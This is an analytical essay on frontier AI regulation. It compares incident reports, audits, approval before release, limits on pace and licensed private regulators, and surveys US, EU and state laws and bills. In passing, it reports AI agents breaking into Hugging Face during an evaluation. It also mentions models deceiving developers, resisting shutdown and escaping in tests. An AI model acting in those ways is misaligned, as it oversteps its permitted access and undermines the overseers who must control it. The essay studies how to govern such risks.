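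An expiry date forces the legislature to vote again on a rule that may have become outdated or that mainly protects established companies. But it also lets opponents of a good rule end it by delaying the vote. Congress could set an expiry date only for powers to block or delay models, which are the most useful for excluding rivals, and keep the duty to report incidents in force until it votes to repeal it.

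## Which failures each form of oversight can correct

Even with safeguards against capture, regulators are imperfect. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz argued for comparing real markets with real governments. He criticised what he called the "nirvana approach", in which an economist shows that a market falls short of an ideal and concludes that government should step in, without asking what a real government would do. Kenneth Arrow had argued that free enterprise spends too little on research. Demsetz replied that Arrow had found a fault in the market but had not shown that a public agency would do better.

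Suppose society loses $1 billion a year because frontier developers skip precautions. An agency costs $50 million to run, its rules cost companies $100 million, and its mistakes delay harmless models at a cost of $150 million. If it prevents 40% of the loss, society saves $400 million at a total cost of $300 million, even though a perfect regulator would prevent more than twice as much. If it prevents only 25%, society would be better off without it. Premise 6 holds in this example if the agency prevents more than 30% of the loss.

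Demsetz's warning against comparing real institutions with ideal ones applies to critics of regulation too. They make this mistake if they compare a slow, understaffed agency with courts that always identify who caused the harm and companies that can always pay damages.

### Incident reports, whistleblowers and audits

A reporting law requires developers to tell officials about certain failures within a fixed time. This narrows the gap between what developers and officials know, and other developers can learn from the reports that their own systems may have the same fault. Other companies disclosed breaches of their own after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, and a reporting law would make such disclosures routine.

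But a company may hide an incident. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $20 million in bad publicity if it became public, and there is a one-in-ten chance that officials will discover it if the developer stays silent. The developer will report it only if the fine for concealment exceeds $180 million. If protected whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery to one in two, a fine above $20 million is enough. If officials keep reports confidential, so that reporting costs the developer only $2 million, almost any fine is enough. But confidentiality withholds information from customers and victims, who also want to know about accidents. A law could let officials publish the lessons first and the company's name later.

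Incident reporting also depends on what counts as an incident. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on frontier models, would require reports of stolen model weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, deception would count only if it happened outside a designed evaluation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the intrusion as a loss of control rather than as deception.

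Independent audits can check what a company reports, but an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its safety plan may approve a company whose plan is weak. The FRONTIER Act is meant to solve this with two kinds of check. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The government would license IVOs, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether they were independent of the industry.

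Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could let a developer skip a worthwhile precaution. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and an expected catastrophic harm of $40 billion would pass. A $1 billion precaution that halved the harm would save society a net $19 billion, but the model would pass without it. An efficient standard would require each further precaution that is worth its cost.

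Reports and audits do little to slow a race between developers, because a developer can comply with both and still gain from being first. They may help indirectly if they let each developer confirm that its rivals are keeping to an agreed limit.

### Approval before release

If a developer needs an official's permission to release a model, the official can consider the harm to third parties that the developer would ignore. The developer also has to supply evidence of safety, which narrows the gap between what the developer knows and what the official knows. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) makes a formal case for this approach and explains why liability or taxes alone may not be enough.

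The model has one developer and two periods. Nobody knows at first how much harm a new product will do to the population, but the harm grows with the number of users. The developer bears only as much of that harm as a single household does, so without regulation it releases some products that make society worse off. It can first test the product on a limited group of users, which may reveal how harmful it is, and then decide whether to release it to everyone.

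Making the developer pay for all the harm would work if the developer and the government agreed about the risk. Suppose each user gains $100 from the product, which the developer collects in the price, and the government expects each user to cause $150 of harm to others. A developer with the same estimate would not release the product. A more optimistic developer that expected $60 of harm would release it, expecting to make $40 per user after paying damages. By the government's estimate, society would then lose $50 per user. The paper assumes that developers are usually more optimistic than the government.

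A tax that the government sets in advance, using its own estimate, can correct the final release decision. Officials could tax away all the revenue from a harmful product, and the developer would withdraw it. The number of people in the test is harder to correct. An optimistic developer expects good news and underestimates the harm to test users, so it wants to test on too many people. The ideal tax would therefore be higher for optimists, but the government cannot observe what a developer believes, and every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

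Bankruptcy makes this worse. If a developer never has to pay more than its revenue, making it pay for actual harm fails for both the test and the final release, even when everyone agrees about the risk. A tax charged in advance still works for the final release but not for the test.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator control the numbers directly. In the first stage it either allows full release, if the expected harm is low enough, or sets a maximum number of test users. In the second stage it looks at the results and either approves the product or orders its withdrawal. When the product is too risky for immediate release, the best number of test users is

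κ × (αΛN / κ)<sup>1/(1 − α)</sup>, up to a maximum of κ

N is the number of potential users, κ is the number of test users that would reveal the harm for certain, and α describes how quickly a test becomes more informative as it grows. Λ is the expected value of the information per potential user, divided by the expected net harm per test user.

Suppose a product has 100 million potential users, a test on a million people would certainly reveal the harm, and a test on 250,000 would reveal it half the time (α = 0.5). Being able to decide after the test is worth $1 per potential user, or $100 million in all, and testing causes an expected net harm of $100 per test user. If the present and the future count equally, Λ is 0.01 and the formula gives a test on 250,000 people. That test has an expected cost of $25 million and a 50% chance of producing information worth $100 million, so society's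 expected net gain is $25 million. A developer that agreed about the value of the information but put the net harm at $50 per test user would want to test on the full million. By the government's estimate of $100 per test user, the larger test would cost $100 million and produce information worth the same amount, leaving no net benefit.

In the model, this policy produces the best possible outcome by the government's estimate, with or without bankruptcy. If the developer's optimism is correct, however, it blocks useful products. The regulator must also be able to see the test results and put a value on the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues list regulatory capture, the difficulty of measuring harm, the cost of compliance and harm that crosses borders as problems for real regulators.

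Testing a product on a small group of customers before wider release works better for some products than others. Britain's financial regulator has let firms test new services this way since 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have copied it. A failed test of a financial service might cost some customers money. A small test of an AI model would reveal common faults but could easily miss a rare misuse by one determined criminal. This approach also addresses only harm from customers' use of the product. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the main model involved had any customers, so a law that controlled only the release would have applied too late to prevent the break-in.

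Approval only partly addresses the race between developers. If every developer has to wait for a decision, none gains customers by skipping the tests, but they can all keep racing inside their own companies unless the rule also covers internal deployment.

### Limits on the pace of development

A limit on the pace of development directly addresses the race between developers. In Gan's model, a rule that applied to all labs lowered the probability of catastrophe more than near-total restraint by a single lab did. A government could cap the computing power that companies use for research, require a wait between generations of models, or forbid some kinds of research until developers meet certain conditions.

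Officials need to know more to limit the pace of AI progress than to enforce a reporting duty, because they have to choose the pace, define progress and detect secret research. If they set the limit too low, they delay medicines and other benefits. If they measure only computing power, companies may advance through better algorithms. A limit could also preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it began.

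Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. The ban might cover models already on sale if any one of these abilities were enough, but if all were required, a model could become very dangerous before the ban applied.

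Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a narrower bill against models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable ones with little human help. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A shutdown power can limit the damage from an accident, but it does not remove developers' incentive to race each other.

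### Licensed private regulators

Governments could also license private companies to do much of the regulating. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that public agencies lack the technical ability to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards bodies have no democratic right to decide how much risk the public should bear. They cite an international standard for managing AI that calls for companies to set objectives such as "fairness" but lets each company define them.

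Under their proposal, the government sets the required result and private regulators compete over how to achieve it. For self-driving cars, it might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might use machine learning to find dangerous driving in the vehicles' data, while another might require different software. Every car company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could switch to a cheaper or more efficient one. A regulator whose clients had too many accidents could lose its licence. Holding all regulators to the same public standard is meant to prevent them from competing by being lenient.

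For the threat to be credible, Hadfield and Clark say, the government needs enough expertise to measure results and must ensure that several regulators can survive in each market, perhaps by limiting the share that any one of them serves. Companies must also be able to switch regulators without much difficulty.

These conditions are hard to meet for frontier AI because catastrophes, unlike car accidents, are too rare to count. If one regulator's clients had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, they would have a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years. With a regulator twice as good, the chance would be 95%. The government would therefore learn almost nothing from a decade without a catastrophe about which regulator deserved its licence. Officials would have to rely on indirect measures, such as how often agents escape in tests, and companies might learn to do well on these without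 becoming safer.

The regulators would also have few customers. If five developers divided their business among three regulators, revoking one regulator's licence could leave two developers without a regulator, so officials might hesitate to do it. Jack Clark also has an interest in the design, because his company, Anthropic, would be a customer. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every case. Their proposal looks more promising for frequent, measurable harms than for the disasters that are the main argument for overseeing frontier developers.

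### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Harm to outsiders | Race between developers | Unequal information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Helps indirectly, by giving victims and courts evidence | Little effect | Helps, mostly after something has gone wrong | Companies may hide incidents or avoid looking for them |
| Independent audits | Help if auditors can reject weak safeguards | Little effect, unless they verify a common limit | Help most of all | The auditor may depend on the company that pays it |
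| Approval before release | Helps directly | Helps partly, because rivals also wait | Helps, because developers must supply evidence | Causes delay and can miss internal use |
| Limits on pace | Help by leaving more time for safety work | Help directly | No help, and need good information to work | Officials may choose the wrong pace |
| Licensed private regulators | Help if the government can measure the right results | Little effect, unless the required results include a limit on pace | Help, by paying for new ways to test systems | Rare disasters are hard to measure, and customers are few |

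No form of oversight does well on every criterion. Reporting and audits require the least knowledge and do the least damage if they prove unnecessary, but they leave most of the pressure on developers to race in place. Limits on the pace of development relieve more of that pressure, but they require more knowledge and do more damage if they prove unnecessary.

### What the laws and bills contain

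The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Operations" are the calculations that a computer performs to train a model.

| Law or bill | Whom it covers | What it compels | Who checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force; power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026) | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
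| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, protect some whistleblowers | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | Broadly the same large developers | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
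| FRONTIER Act (in a House committee) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers by revenue and spending | Publish reports on models, report incidents; larger developers also need a framework, audits and, at the top, an IVO | A new official in the Commerce Department, auditors and IVOs | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaching an emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Developers of very large models, if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion | Test models, publish safety plans and reports, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | A federal judge can halt a model |

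Illinois has a related law, SB 315, which passed shortly before the federal proposals of June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trahan's office lists it with the California and New York laws that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would override on audits, incident reporting and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. California added two audit laws in autumn 2026 that go further than SB 53, which does not itself require an independent audit.

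The maximum penalties differ widely. At Anthropic's rate of revenue in the first half of 2026, the European maximum would be about $980 million, almost a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that ignored an emergency order for 90 days could owe $900 million for a single violation, about a ninth of what Anthropic would take in over those 90 days at the same rate. A wilful breach would also be a crime.

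All of these laws and bills rely at least partly on safety plans that companies write themselves. The European law limits companies' discretion by requiring them to deal with systemic risks. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for the plans. California's SB 53 mainly requires a company to follow the plan it wrote, so a vague plan is safer for the company than a precise one.

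The thresholds leave gaps too. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company needs both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years to reach the second tier. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue would therefore avoid the framework and audit duties. According to the summary, the bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms allowed companies to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover those models.

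None of the enacted laws in the table limits the pace of development in general. The closest is the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a particular model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer objected. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first. That gives developers more protection from a hasty or political decision, but it could delay action when a dangerous system is already running.

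Both bills would reserve these powers for very large dangers, such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale. Officials might therefore have been unable to use the emergency powers against the intrusions of 2026 unless they had foreseen something much worse. Two other bills, one by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and one by Trahan, would address smaller incidents by letting hacking victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents, Crowell & Moring reports.

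### The dispute over state laws

The FRONTIER Act was still before committees when Trahan began to rewrite it. On 19 November she released an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

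At a panel on 1 December, the head of a technology trade group argued that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But a national rule that overrides state laws removes them as a backup if the federal agency fails. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

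Under Trahan's revised approach, states could still respond to new dangers, although someone would have to decide which laws count as stronger. If a state law required faster incident reports but exempted more companies, courts might need years to decide whether it was stronger.

### Enforcement so far

These laws have little enforcement history to judge. New York's law has not taken effect, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the most prominent state case, is undecided. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several developers.

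Some of the federal government's most visible action on AI has been against states. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the department and xAI sued over Colorado's broad 2024 AI law. Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one before any court ruled. In Utah, Fiefia's bill to require safety plans and incident reports passed a House committee without opposition. It failed after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

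This record supports Demsetz's warning. A law's supporters may design it for a government that wants to enforce it, but a later government may be indifferent or hostile to it. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this by letting state attorneys general enforce most of its ordinary duties. But only the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order, so a Secretary who opposed AI regulation could leave that power unused.

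### Staff and money

A regulator also needs staff who understand frontier models and enough computing power to test them. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That averages $100 million a year, which Anthropic earns in about 27 hours. If skilled staff cost $500,000 each, $100 million would pay for 200 of them but leave nothing for computing power.

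The comparison does not mean the agency needs a developer's budget. An inspector who checks a test costs much less than the team that built the model, and a small levy on the largest developers could pay for many inspectors. But Trahan's office lists no funding in the FRONTIER Act as introduced. Under the bill, a new official would have to write three major sets of rules within 180 days, license IVOs, receive incident reports and maintain a public register.

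Private auditors would do some of the work, but officials would still have to recognise a poor audit. A weak agency might license every auditor that applied, giving developers official approval without much scrutiny. If Congress cannot provide enough staff for every duty at once, it would do better to start with incident reports and a few thorough audits than to require approvals that nobody can properly assess.

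### Developers in other countries

National law can reach foreign companies that sell in the country. The European Act already applies to American developers that offer their models in Europe, and the FRONTIER Act would cover any developer of a large enough model that operates in American interstate or foreign commerce. A government can fine such a company's local business or block its service, but it cannot easily inspect a laboratory abroad, and it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

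Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Developers must keep at least 500 test questions of each kind. The standard shows that a government can write precise tests quickly, but many of China's rules aim to protect the party-state's control over public discussion as well as people's safety. An American regulator could not tell from a passing result whether a model could escape from its developer's computers.

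Countries could still agree on some tests. Hadfield and Clark suggest that one government could accept the work of a private regulator in another country if both recognised the same standard. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo said in September he planned a bill to let American AI companies, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety measures and ways to verify them. Shared tests would let both governments judge some of each other's claims without handing over the models, though they would not stop either country from racing.
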